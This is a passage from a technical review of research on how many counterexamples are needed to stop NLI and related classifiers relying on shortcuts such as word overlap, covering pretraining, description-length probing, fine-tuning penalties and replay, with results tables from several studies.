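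| Answer 1 if the intended feature is present, otherwise 0 | Right | Right | Right | Right |

Before any intended-only examples were added, the models behaved as if they followed the rule in the top row. As the number of these examples grew, the models' behaviour changed in two phases.

As intended-only examples were added, up to about 2,000 or 1% of the data, accuracy rose on both kinds of sequence with the intended feature but stayed flat or fell on the two kinds without it. This fits a model that has begun to answer 1 even when there is no 2, but still doesn't use the intended feature. All four accuracies rose together only with larger additions, and no rule about the number 2 can produce that pattern.

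Jha and colleagues confirmed this by comparing how often a model answered 1 on sequences with both features and on sequences with only the shortcut. Both kinds contain a 2, so a model that only looks for a 2 can't tell them apart. The difference between the two rates stayed flat in the first phase and then grew towards its maximum.

Shortcut-only examples produced a similar pattern, but the results varied more and the shift to the intended feature was less complete. For the two hardest features, even 100,000 shortcut-only examples did not produce high accuracy on intended-only sequences, although accuracy on the other three types of sequence became perfect. The models seem to have learned to check the intended feature only when a sequence contained a 2 and to keep answering 0 otherwise.

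#### What each kind of counterexample improves

Jha and colleagues also fitted a regression to all the models, controlling for training set size and label balance. The coefficients below are standardised, and the regression uses the logarithm of the number of examples.

| Examples added | Both features | Neither | Shortcut-only | Intended-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut-only | −0.44 | −0.11 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
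| Intended-only | 0.28 | −0.72 | −0.14 | 0.46 |

The 0.37 and the 0.03 are the main results. Shortcut-only examples improved accuracy on shortcut-only sequences but had no significant effect on intended-only ones (p = 0.25). They also lowered accuracy on sequences with both features. Min's inversions similarly lowered accuracy on the entailed overlap pairs in HANS.

In NLI, a shortcut-only counterexample to the overlap heuristic is a pair with full overlap but no entailment. A program can make one by swapping a sentence's subject and object. An intended-only counterexample is an entailed pair without the overlap, such as "The doctor paid the actor" and "A physician gave money to a performer". No simple grammatical rule produces such pairs, so a person has to write them. Jha and colleagues also say that it may be impossible to separate a sentence's meaning from every cue in its wording. Repairs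 in NLI therefore mostly add shortcut-only examples, the kind that did least to promote the intended feature.

The comparison is too harsh, though, because Jha's initial training set contained no counterexamples of either kind, while MNLI contains many of one kind. Only 2,158 of its roughly 130,000 entailed pairs have full overlap, so most entailed pairs break the strict heuristic. Many of them still share most of their words, so a model could learn a looser rule that more overlap makes entailment more likely.

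HANS can't settle the matter because every pair in it has full word overlap, so it covers only two of Jha's four columns ("both features" and "shortcut-only"). The other two require pairs with little overlap, some entailed and some not.

#### How far the 1% figure carries over

The number of counterexamples needed depended heavily on the intended feature. When the model only had to find a 1, ten shortcut-only examples alongside 100,000 sequences with both features were enough. When it had to find two equal neighbours, 100,000 shortcut-only examples made it drop the shortcut. But it used the intended feature properly only when there were also many intended-only examples.

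The two kinds of example also interacted. For the hardest feature, with at most ten intended-only examples in the training data, no number of shortcut-only examples changed accuracy on intended-only sequences. When intended-only examples made up around 1% of the data, adding shortcut-only ones could lower that accuracy. Jha and colleagues suspect that the model then used other patterns that worked in training but failed on new numbers, such as particular pairs of numbers.

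Treating 1% as a rule for NLI would be a mistake. All the models started from the same 200,000 sequences, so the experiment can't show whether the threshold is 2,000 examples or 1% of the data. In MNLI, 2,000 examples would be about 0.5% of the data. Min's 405 examples fall far below both thresholds, yet BERT improved on constructions not included in those examples. Pretraining is the most likely reason, since the LSTM had to learn the intended feature from scratch.

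### A statistical test for leftover shortcuts

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a much stricter target than breaking one heuristic. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature says anything about the label by itself. For a feature xᵢ and two possible labels,

p(y = 1 | xᵢ = 1) = ½

With three labels, each would have a probability of one third. "Amazing" usually signals a positive film review, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence. Gardner and colleagues conclude that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious if the aim is to test or teach language understanding.

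Their model of how such correlations arise is simple. Imagine that a writer draws examples from a perfectly balanced pool. Whenever one combines the word "amazing" with a negative label, the writer throws it away with probability r and draws again. All the positive examples with the word survive, but only a fraction 1 − r of the negative ones do, so the positive share becomes

½ / (½ + ½(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

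If r is 0.2, the share is 56%. Collecting more data in the same way leaves it at 56%, however large the dataset becomes, and only makes the imbalance easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues measure this with a standard test statistic, where p̂ is the observed share, p₀ the balanced share and n the number of examples with the feature:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

A test of all 28,000 words in SNLI used a strict threshold, equivalent to a z of about 5, to allow for the number of tests. In a two-label task, a word that appears with one label 56% of the time would cross that threshold after about 2,000 occurrences.

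Many ordinary words crossed it in SNLI. "For" and "to" had the strongest link to neutral pairs, and "there" had the strongest link to entailment. To test whether a model used such words, Gardner and colleagues gave an SNLI-trained model inputs in which one sentence was a single word and the other was empty. For each label, the average probability the model gave that label differed by 8 to 15 percentage points between the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. One-word inputs are very unnatural, so this doesn't show how much the words matter in full sentences.

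The test also applies to features other than words, such as full overlap in MNLI. With three labels, p₀ is a third, and overlap has a z of about 58. Adding 405 inversions lowers it only to about 49. By this standard, the additions barely repair the dataset, although they change BERT's behaviour a great deal. Full balance would require 4,055 additions rather than the 1,897 calculated above, because only a third of the overlapping pairs could be entailed. The test is useful for finding features that a model might exploit, but it doesn't predict how many counterexamples will change the model's behaviour.

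Gardner and colleagues also ask when edited examples remove these correlations. The practical answer is to change the label in half of the edits, though this relies on strong independence assumptions that they admit real edits won't meet. Suppose 80% of the reviews containing a word are positive, and the editors keep that word. If half of the edits change the label, 50% of the edited reviews with the word are positive. If every edit changes the label, only 20% are positive, which is just as unbalanced in the other direction.

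Two earlier sets of edits by Gardner and others show how results differed with the share of edits that changed the label. In a set of yes/no questions, roughly 40% of the edits changed the label, and almost no word in the edited questions had a detectable link to the answer. In a set of film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many words with a detectable link to the label as the originals did.

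Kaushik's revisions, which always reverse the label, still work as intended because they balance the seed examples as long as every seed has a revision. A set of edits that changes half the labels is balanced by itself. Someone planning an augmentation set needs to decide whether to balance the added examples or the whole mixture.

### Why full balance is the wrong target

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) argues that removing every such correlation is neither possible nor desirable. It extends the definition of a competency problem from single words to combinations of words. Suppose a training set has four reviews, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the set is perfectly balanced. A model can still memorise the four word pairs and then wrongly label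 "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good".

If pairs of words were balanced too, "not good" would have to be positive as often as negative, and a model could learn nothing from the four reviews. If every combination of words up to the length of the longest text were balanced, no signal would remain. There may be a level of balance between too little and too much, but Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that anyone knows how to find it.

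Schwartz and Stanovsky also think that some of these correlations are worth learning. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader with no other information should assume so. A dataset in which half the recipients were unhappy would stop a model from learning this. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, where they don't want the model to have a default, and they accept that balancing can remove some harmful correlations. They object to complete balance as a goal, which is only a weak argument against adding a few hundred examples aimed at one known heuristic.

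Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows how unnatural complete balance would be even in a tiny artificial language. Each sentence names a food, adds a verb such as "was" or "wasn't", and ends with an adjective. Reviewers must like all foods equally for no part of the sentence to predict the sentiment. They must also negate the verb exactly half the time in both positive and negative reviews, writing "wasn't disappointing" as often as "was delicious". A larger grammar adds more such conditions. Eisenstein concludes that someone who knows the task has to choose which correlations are harmful. The correlation between food and sentiment is a good candidate, because changing the food doesn't change the sentiment.

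Word overlap is harder to classify. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate features that are irrelevant to the label from features that are necessary but not sufficient. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor". Replacing "doctor" in the hypothesis with "guard" reduces the overlap and removes the entailment. So a good NLI model should use overlap together with word order and grammar, and a repair that made it ignore overlap would go too far. Joshi and colleagues also find that balancing the data doesn't make a model perform equally well with and without a feature of this kind.

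The choice of test set can also affect how many counterexamples a model seems to need. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned models on MNLI without counterexamples and tested them on two sets of non-entailed pairs with high overlap. BERT got 12.9% right on HANS and 82.5% right on pairs from MNLI's own development set, while RoBERTa-large got 56.2% and 93.6%. Joshi and colleagues attribute the difference to constructions in HANS that are rare in MNLI. Someone choosing a size might conclude from the MNLI pairs that BERT needed very few counterexamples, and from HANS that it needed many.

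### A procedure for choosing a size

No formula in this literature gives the right number of counterexamples, so finding it requires a small experiment on the model and data in question. The following procedure combines the most useful parts of the studies above.

1. Count the training examples on which the heuristic applies, and how many of them support and contradict it. Leave out contradicting examples that another easy cue explains, as negation does for about half of those in MNLI. The difference between the counts gives a rough upper end for the sizes to try.
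2. Choose one or two constructions for the counterexamples and keep several others out of training. Use some of the held-out constructions to choose the size and save the rest for a final test. Each group needs cases where the heuristic is right as well as cases where it fails, and some examples where it doesn't apply.
3. Make nested sets that roughly double in size, such as 50, 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600. Because each set contains all the smaller ones, a change in accuracy can't come from replacing good examples with bad ones. Repeat this with at least one other random draw.
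4. Train the model in the way that the final version will use. A size that works when training continues on counterexamples alone says little about a size for mixing them into the original data.
5. Use at least five random seeds for each size, and more if the results vary widely. HANS scores vary so much between runs that a single run could make almost any size look best.
6. Stop at the smallest size after which average accuracy on the held-out constructions no longer rises by more than the variation between runs. Average the cases where the heuristic is right and where it fails, and check that accuracy on the original task hasn't dropped.

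Applying the last step to Min's inversion sets gives a fairly clear answer, since tripling the set from 405 to 1,215 examples raised the average accuracy by one point. These results are for the overlap constructions other than subject/object swaps. Where the heuristic fails, accuracy was 30% without additions, then 44%, 64% and 66% with the three set sizes, from smallest to largest. Where the heuristic is right, it was 96%, 93%, 77% and 77%. The averages of the two are 63%, 68.5%, 70.5% and 71.5%.

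Adding a different kind of example would have been more useful than adding more inversions, since the mixed set of 405 inversions and passives did slightly better across all of HANS than 1,215 inversions alone.

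## What pretraining contributes

Min's 405 inversions helped BERT on constructions that none of them contained, while even 100,000 shortcut-only examples were not always enough for the LSTM that Jha and colleagues trained from scratch. These experiments used different tasks and networks, so the contrast doesn't prove that pretraining made the difference. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) made a closer comparison in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. They trained two copies of BERT, one pretrained and one with random starting weights, on MNLI, where both saw the same few counterexamples. Over five runs, the pretrained copy averaged 62.5% on HANS and the other averaged 49.9%, which is chance.

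The likely reason is that a pretrained network needs to change much less during fine-tuning. When a classifier gets a subject/object swap wrong, its loss on that example is high, and the next update moves the weights towards values that make the right answer more likely. BERT already represents the difference between subjects and objects, so a small change can connect that difference to the label, and the same change affects other sentences with subjects and objects. A network without pretraining has to learn that representation from the training examples. If only a few of them require it, the network can lower its loss just as well by memorising those few.

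If this is right, the number of counterexamples needed should depend on how easily a model can read the intended feature from its input.

### Measuring extractability

The obvious measure, which can mislead, is the accuracy of a probe, a small classifier that predicts the feature from the model's internal representations. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) trained one probe to predict each word's part of speech from the lowest layer of ELMo, and another to predict tags that they had assigned to words at random. The first probe scored 93.7%, and the second scored 96.3% even though it could only have memorised the random tags.

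They proposed description length instead, the measure in bits that Jha and colleagues later applied to their number sequences. In the online version, a sender and a receiver both have the inputs, but only the sender has the labels.

1. The sender and receiver agree on a network and a training procedure, and divide the *n* labels into blocks that end at positions t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n.
2. The sender transmits the first block without a model. With K possible labels, each one costs log₂ K bits.
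3. Both train the network on all the labels sent so far. The sender uses its predictions to encode the next block, and a label to which the network gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
4. They repeat the third step, training from a larger set each time, until the receiver has every label.

The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their inputs),

where i runs from 1 to S − 1 and pᵢ is the network trained on the first tᵢ labels.

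Here is a made-up case with 16 examples and two labels. The columns give the probability that the network assigns to each correct label and the number of bits needed to encode the block.

| Labels sent | Labels used for training | Easy feature: probability | Easy feature: cost | Hard feature: probability | Hard feature: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 3–4 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
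| 5–8 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 2.95 |
| 9–16 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Total | | | 3.84 | | 7.54 |

After eight examples the network predicts both features equally well, so its final accuracy wouldn't distinguish them. But the labels for the hard feature take about twice as many bits to send, because the network took longer to learn it. Sending the labels without a model would take 16 bits. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) divides that number by the online length to get a "compression" score, which here is 4.2 for the easy feature and 2.1 for the hard one. The paper uses this score to measure how easily a probe can extract cues such as word overlap from NLI models.

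In the part-of-speech experiment, the real tags took about 173,000 bits to encode and the random ones took 302,000, so description length ranked the two tasks correctly, which accuracy had not done.

### Relative extractability and the number of counterexamples

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tested whether description length predicts how many counterexamples a model needs. They compared the shortcut feature s with the intended feature t:

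relative extractability = MDL(s) / MDL(t)

MDL here is the online description length. A ratio above 1 means the intended feature is easier to learn than the shortcut, and a ratio near 0 means it is far harder.

The first experiment used the number sequences from Jha's experiment, with between 0% and 50% of the 200,000 training sequences replaced by counterexamples that had the shortcut but not the intended feature. When the intended feature was the presence of a 1, which is about as easy to detect as the shortcut, the LSTM made no errors with 0.1% counterexamples (200 sequences). When the intended feature was that the first and last numbers matched, the LSTM failed even with a large share of counterexamples.

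The same experiment shows that the measure is rough. Lovering and colleagues needed about 398,000 bits for matching first and last numbers and 242,000 for two equal neighbours, whereas Jha and colleagues had found the equal neighbours harder. Both of Lovering and colleagues' figures exceed the 200,000 bits needed to encode the labels without any model, because the networks overfitted the small early blocks and then gave low probabilities to correct labels in later ones. The measure can separate easy features from hard ones, but the difficulty it assigns to a feature depends on the network and settings.

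In the main experiment, they had the model classify English sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. They combined three grammatical rules with several shortcuts to make 20 tasks. The table shows three of the combinations.

| Intended feature | Shortcut feature | Both features (grammatical) | Shortcut only (ungrammatical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verb agrees with its subject | The noun just before the verb is singular | "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman." | "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman." |
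| "Ever" falls within the scope of a negation | The sentence contains a negation | "No student who was wrong ever resigned." | "The student who was not wrong ever resigned." |
| "What" has a matching gap after the verb | The main verb is in the past tense | "I knew what he recognized yesterday." | "I knew what he recognized someone yesterday." |

Each training set started with 2,000 sentences, half with both features and half with neither. Lovering and colleagues added shortcut-only sentences at rates of up to 50% and recorded the lowest rate at which the model's F-score (which combines precision and recall) exceeded 0.99. They tested four pretrained models (BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5) and an LSTM with pretrained word vectors but no other pretraining.

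Models needed fewer counterexamples on tasks with higher relative extractability. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, where −1 is a perfect inverse ranking. On the tasks with the highest relative extractability, the pretrained models used the intended feature without any counterexamples, although the shortcut predicted every training label just as well. The LSTM had a correlation of −0.58, but it could learn the intended feature in only 11 of the 20 tasks even with no shortcut present. Its correlation also disappeared when the researchers replaced description length with a similar measure based on validation loss, while the pretrained models' correlations stayed between −0.56 and −0.81.

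These are correlations across 20 tasks, and Lovering and colleagues point out that they haven't shown that extractability causes the difference. Part of the relationship is also almost guaranteed by how they measured extractability. In the English tasks, they estimated MDL(t) by training a model to separate sentences with both features from shortcut-only sentences. The counterexamples teach the same distinction, so a feature that takes many examples to learn in that test will probably take many counterexamples too. The measurement doesn't guarantee that the shortcut matters as well, but in most cases comparing the two features predicted the required rate better than the difficulty of either one alone.

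The ratio is therefore more useful for explaining a result than for planning a repair. Measuring it takes a labelled set of shortcut-only examples, and someone who has one can train on growing portions of it instead. The ratio does help explain why a repair stalls, because fine-tuning may never get the model to use the intended feature if pretraining has left that feature much harder to read than the shortcut.

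### How much pretraining it takes

A model can detect a feature without preferring it. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, separated detection from preference by varying the amount of pretraining. They pretrained RoBERTa models from scratch on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, three per amount, and added the public RoBERTa-base, which they estimate had seen about 30 billion words.

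The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 20 classification tasks with ambiguous training data. In one task, every sentence labelled 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" and also contained "the", while every sentence labelled 0 had neither property. A model could label all of these correctly using either the grammatical rule about the verb or the shortcut of looking for "the". The test sentences came from other templates and had only one of the two properties. The researchers scored each model by correlating its answers with the labels the grammatical rule would give, so a model following the grammar scores 1 and a model following the shortcut scores −1.

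In further runs, they replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training data with sentences that had only one of the properties, labelled according to the grammatical rule. With 10,000 training examples, that meant 10, 30 or 100 sentences. They did 3,471 fine-tuning runs in all.

| Words of pretraining | With ambiguous data only | Disambiguating share at which most models switched to the grammatical rule |
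|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Shortcut | Switch incomplete even at 1% |
| 10 million | Shortcut | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Shortcut | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Shortcut | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Grammatical rule more often, but the shortcut in many runs | Switch already under way at 0% |

Most of the models that chose the shortcut could detect the grammatical feature. Warstadt and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning each model on unambiguous data for one feature at a time, and nearly all of them did well. The exceptions were models pretrained on less than 100 million words, which did poorly on two features, the presence of an adjective and a construction found in sentences like "Sue is eager to sleep". So a model may need only a few million words to detect a grammatical feature, but billions to choose it over a simpler one. The result fits the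 missed connection hypothesis, since a handful of examples can teach a model to prefer a feature much faster than they can teach it to detect one.

Averages over the 20 tasks hide large differences between them. Hardly any model relied on sentence length, even with no disambiguating examples, but most strongly preferred to classify by title case. When title case competed with the presence of an irregular past-tense verb, the public RoBERTa switched to the verb rule after 10 disambiguating sentences, while the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100. With 100 sentences, the models pretrained on 1 million words stopped using title case but did not switch to the verb rule, much like Jha's LSTM.

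The design limits how far these shares apply to NLI. The disambiguating sentences included both intended-only and shortcut-only examples, whereas repairs in NLI mostly add shortcut-only ones. The 1-million-word models were also smaller, with 45 million parameters instead of 125 million, so the amount of text may not be the only reason they did worst. Each grammatical feature is a single property of one sentence, but Warstadt and colleagues note that entailment depends on a mixture of grammar, meaning and knowledge of the world. They expect a preference for such mixed features to need more data. RoBERTa-base still relies on shortcuts in NLI, even though it preferred grammatical features in these tasks.

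### The counterexamples already in the data

If pretrained models need so few counterexamples, the ones that a dataset contains by accident may already help them. Tu and colleagues tested this on MNLI and on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a dataset of about 364,000 question pairs where the task is to decide whether the two questions mean the same thing. The challenge set for QQP is PAWS, where swapping words changes the meaning, as in "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" The table gives mean accuracy in per cent.

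| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

Pretraining, larger networks and more pretraining text all helped on HANS. They made little difference on PAWS, where BERT-base did worse with pretraining than without it.

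Tu and colleagues found 727 pairs in MNLI that resemble the HANS counterexamples, with every word of the hypothesis in the premise and a label other than "entailment". (McCoy and colleagues had counted 261, perhaps because they matched words more strictly.) To test whether the models depended on such pairs, Tu and colleagues ranked all the non-entailed pairs in MNLI by word overlap and removed them in increasing numbers, starting with the highest overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell steadily as they removed more. Removing 6.4% of the training data this way left most pretrained models close to chance, while removing the same number of random examples did not. RoBERTa-large did slightly better than the others.

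This result shows that the models needed non-entailed pairs with high overlap, but it doesn't show that 727 of them were enough. The 6.4% of MNLI that was removed is about 25,000 pairs, most of which have high but not complete overlap. Removing them also made the amount of overlap a better predictor of entailment in the remaining data, so relying on overlap worked better during training.

The results on PAWS may be weak because counterexamples of the PAWS kind, of which QQP has only 247, seem harder to learn from. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on each challenge set, accuracy on HANS quickly reached 100%, but on PAWS the models had difficulty reaching 90% even with all 11,990 training examples. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS, and have more complex grammar.

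All the models in these experiments had at most a few hundred million parameters, but evidence from larger models suggests that they are also vulnerable to spurious patterns. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) tests Llama models after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. It compares training data with a low (10%) and a high (90%) rate of a spurious pattern. On one instruction-following task, the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter model was 42.4% at the low rate and 38.2% at the high rate. The 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 37.4% and 35.8%. These differences are small, and the comparison doesn't measure how many counterexamples would remove them.

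### Longer training and auxiliary tasks

Rare counterexamples also take longer to learn. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for 20 passes through MNLI instead of the usual three or four. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples levelled off after about three passes, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until around the tenth. The loss on non-entailed training pairs with at least 80% overlap took more than 15 passes to approach zero.

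Training that stops when accuracy on the original task levels off can therefore end before the model has learned from its counterexamples. Min's three-pass runs, both with and without the inversions, might have scored higher on HANS if they had been longer.

Tu and colleagues also tried training on related tasks at the same time. Each task had its own output layer, and the tasks shared the rest of the network. For MNLI, the auxiliary data were SNLI, QQP and PAWS. For QQP, they were MNLI, SNLI and HANS. Each arrow goes from accuracy without the auxiliary data to accuracy with it.

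| Main task | Model | Original test | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | BERT-base | 84.5 → 83.7 | HANS: 62.5 → 68.2 |
| MNLI | RoBERTa-base | 87.4 → 86.4 | HANS: 74.1 → 72.8 |
| QQP | BERT-base | 90.8 → 91.3 | PAWS: 36.1 → 45.9 |
| QQP | RoBERTa-base | 91.5 → 91.7 | PAWS: 42.6 → 51.7 |

BERT's gain on HANS came almost entirely from the lexical-overlap part, where accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.5%. On the subsequence part, accuracy stayed at about 53%. This matches the mix of counterexamples in MNLI, since 85% of those 727 pairs are cases of lexical overlap that don't also fall under a narrower heuristic.

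The challenge examples in the auxiliary data contributed to the gains, but the ordinary examples contributed more. Leaving out PAWS lowered BERT's score on HANS by 3.6 points, while leaving out QQP lowered it by 5.0. When QQP was the main task, leaving out HANS lowered the score on PAWS by 0.6 points, while leaving out MNLI lowered it by 3.6.

A last experiment gives the paper's best evidence that a few counterexamples matter. Tu and colleagues removed 228 pairs from QQP, about 0.06% of the dataset, whose questions had complete word overlap but different meanings. BERT's accuracy on PAWS with auxiliary training fell from 45.9% to 38.2%, close to the 36.1% it reached without auxiliary data. Removing 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%, as did removing the 727 counterexamples from MNLI. The auxiliary tasks seem to have helped mainly by letting BERT learn more from the counterexamples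 in QQP.

### When fine-tuning installs the heuristic

Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) found in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* that fine-tuning can destroy the protection against heuristics that it otherwise seems to draw from pretraining. They turned each NLI pair into a sentence with a blank between the premise and the hypothesis, and compared the probabilities that RoBERTa-large gave to "yes", "maybe" and "no" in the blank. This let them test the model before training it on any labelled examples. They then fine-tuned it in the same format on 16 to 512 examples per label, drawing five random samples of each size.

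Accuracy on MNLI rose quickly with more examples, while accuracy on HANS fell. In the lexical-overlap part of HANS, the model fine-tuned on the largest samples got nearly all the entailed pairs right but fewer than 10% of the non-entailed pairs. The table shows median scores for the prompted model and for versions trained on 512 examples per label. The comparatives come from Dasgupta and are used here to test models trained on SNLI. The scores on PAWS are F1 instead of accuracy.

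| RoBERTa-large | MNLI | HANS | Comparatives | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no fine-tuning | 51.1 | 62.6 | 64.7 | 51.8 |
| Fine-tuned with the prompt | 84.3 | 54.8 | 50.1 | 29.6 |
| Fine-tuned with the prompt and a penalty | 82.7 | 60.2 | 55.4 | 37.1 |
| Fine-tuned with a new output layer | 81.4 | 52.6 | 49.8 | 26.8 |

The prompted model didn't rely much on overlap, but it was also weak at NLI, getting about half of MNLI right when guessing among three labels would get a third. The scoring also helped it on the cases where the heuristic fails. Utama and colleagues added the probabilities of "maybe" and "no" to get the probability of non-entailment, so a model that spread its probability evenly over the three words would always predict non-entailment. Such a model would still score only 50% on all of HANS, so the prompted model's 62.6% reflects some ability to distinguish entailment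 from non-entailment. Fine-tuning removed most of that advantage.

RoBERTa-large scored 54.8% on HANS here and 77.1% after Tu's training on all of MNLI. Much of the difference is probably due to the number of counterexamples. At MNLI's rates, a sample of 512 examples per label would contain about eight entailed pairs with full overlap and only one to three counterexamples, depending on whose count we use. That is enough data to teach the heuristic but too few counterexamples to correct it. A sample of 16 per label would usually contain no counterexamples.

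This would also explain why longer training helped in one study and not in the other. When Utama and colleagues kept the examples fixed and varied the number of passes over them, accuracy on the HANS cases where the heuristic fails dropped early and stayed low. A model can't learn from counterexamples that its training data lacks, however many passes it makes.

They reduced the damage without adding any counterexamples, by penalising the model for moving its weights θ away from their pretrained values θ*:

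loss = α × (ordinary loss) + (1 − α) × (λ/2) Σ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α grows during training so that the ordinary loss gradually takes over. On HANS, the penalty recovered 5.4 of the 7.8 points lost during fine-tuning, but it lowered accuracy on MNLI by 1.6 points. Freezing the lower 18 of the network's 24 layers gave slightly higher accuracy on HANS, 61.6%, but lowered accuracy on MNLI to 76.5%.

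## Training on the counterexamples without losing the original task

Mixing counterexamples into the original training data rarely harms performance on the original task, but a few hundred of them may have little effect on the classifier. Continuing to train a finished classifier on the counterexamples alone means that only they affect its updates, but the classifier may forget part of what it learned from the original data.

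*Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2020) compared the two on FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia. Its labels are "supported", "refuted" and "not enough info", and a model can often guess the label from the claim alone. The counterexamples came from a "symmetric" set, in which one passage supports each claim and another refutes it. Thorne and Vlachos trained on about 700 of these examples and tested on the rest. The table gives mean percentage accuracy over five runs, first on FEVER and then on the symmetric test examples.

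| Training | ESIM | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER only | 79.9 / 68.4 | 86.9 / 74.8 | 88.1 / 78.3 |
| Counterexamples mixed in | 79.6 / 69.4 | 86.9 / 79.2 | 88.1 / 87.0 |
| Continued on counterexamples | 70.8 / 74.2 | 78.8 / 87.1 | 82.5 / 91.0 |
| Continued, with a plain penalty | 73.3 / 73.3 | 79.9 / 86.7 | 83.1 / 91.0 |
| Continued, with a weighted penalty | 74.6 / 73.2 | 82.2 / 85.1 | 85.1 / 89.6 |

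Mixing the counterexamples into the original training data barely reduced performance on FEVER. Thorne and Vlachos think it helped less on the symmetric examples than continued training did because the 700 counterexamples made up under 1% of the data. But dilution mattered much less for RoBERTa, the stronger pretrained model. Mixing gave it about two thirds of the gain from continued training, compared with about a third for BERT and a sixth for ESIM. I would therefore try mixing first with a well-pretrained model, and continue training on the counterexamples only if mixing doesn't help enough.

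The penalties in the last two rows resemble the one that Utama and colleagues used, but θ* now stands for the weights after training on FEVER:

loss = loss on counterexamples + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

The plain penalty sets every Fᵢ to 1. In elastic weight consolidation, the weighted version, Fᵢ estimates how much a change in weight i would affect the model's predictions on the original data. Training can then change the weights that matter little to FEVER and keep the others nearly fixed. For BERT, this recovered 3.4 of the 8.1 points lost on FEVER but lowered the score on the symmetric examples by 2.0 points.

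### How the damage shows

The first sign of damage is a drop in overall accuracy on the original test set, but that figure doesn't show the cause. Counting how often the model predicts each label on that set, before and after training on the counterexamples, can help explain the drop.

Thorne and Vlachos also took an ESIM model trained on MNLI and continued training it on the all-contradiction antonym set that Liu and colleagues had left out. The model scored almost perfectly on new antonym pairs, but its MNLI accuracy fell to just above chance because it had learned to answer "contradiction" to everything. Elastic weight consolidation reduced this drop. After training on the numerical reasoning set, which has all three labels, MNLI accuracy fell only from 77.9% to 75.4%, or to 76.8% with elastic weight consolidation.

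The FEVER counterexamples have a milder form of the same fault, since none has the label "not enough info". Thorne and Vlachos think this caused the forgetting. If they are right, adding some examples with the missing label might have prevented much of the forgetting, though they didn't try this.

### Keeping some original data in the mix

Between the two extremes, one can keep training a finished classifier on the counterexamples mixed with some of the original examples. This is usually called replay or rehearsal.

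Christopher Román Jaimes describes a complete pipeline of this kind in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (December 2025). The pipeline starts with ELECTRA-Small, a compact pretrained network, already fine-tuned on SNLI.

1. A program scores two-word phrases in the hypotheses by log(count) × log(P(label | phrase) / P(label)), where the count is the number of times the phrase occurs with that label. "Nobody is", for example, occurs 1,784 times, always in contradictions. The program then samples pairs that contain high-scoring phrases.
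2. GPT-5 mini revises each premise so that the label changes.
3. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge each revision, and the program keeps it only if both approve. One of the judges is therefore the model that wrote it.
4. Each pass trains on 58,524 pairs, made up of 14,631 seeds, their 14,631 revisions and 29,262 other SNLI pairs. The program draws the last group afresh for each of the three passes. The learning rate is one fiftieth of the original.

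The test had 468 seeds from SNLI's validation data and their 468 revisions, made in the same way. The last column gives the share of seeds for which the model labelled both versions correctly.

| Training | SNLI | Seeds and revisions | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.4 | 81.6 | 63.5 |
| Continued on seeds and revisions | 84.1 | 90.4 | 81.0 |
| Continued, with other SNLI pairs | 88.4 | 90.3 | 81.0 |

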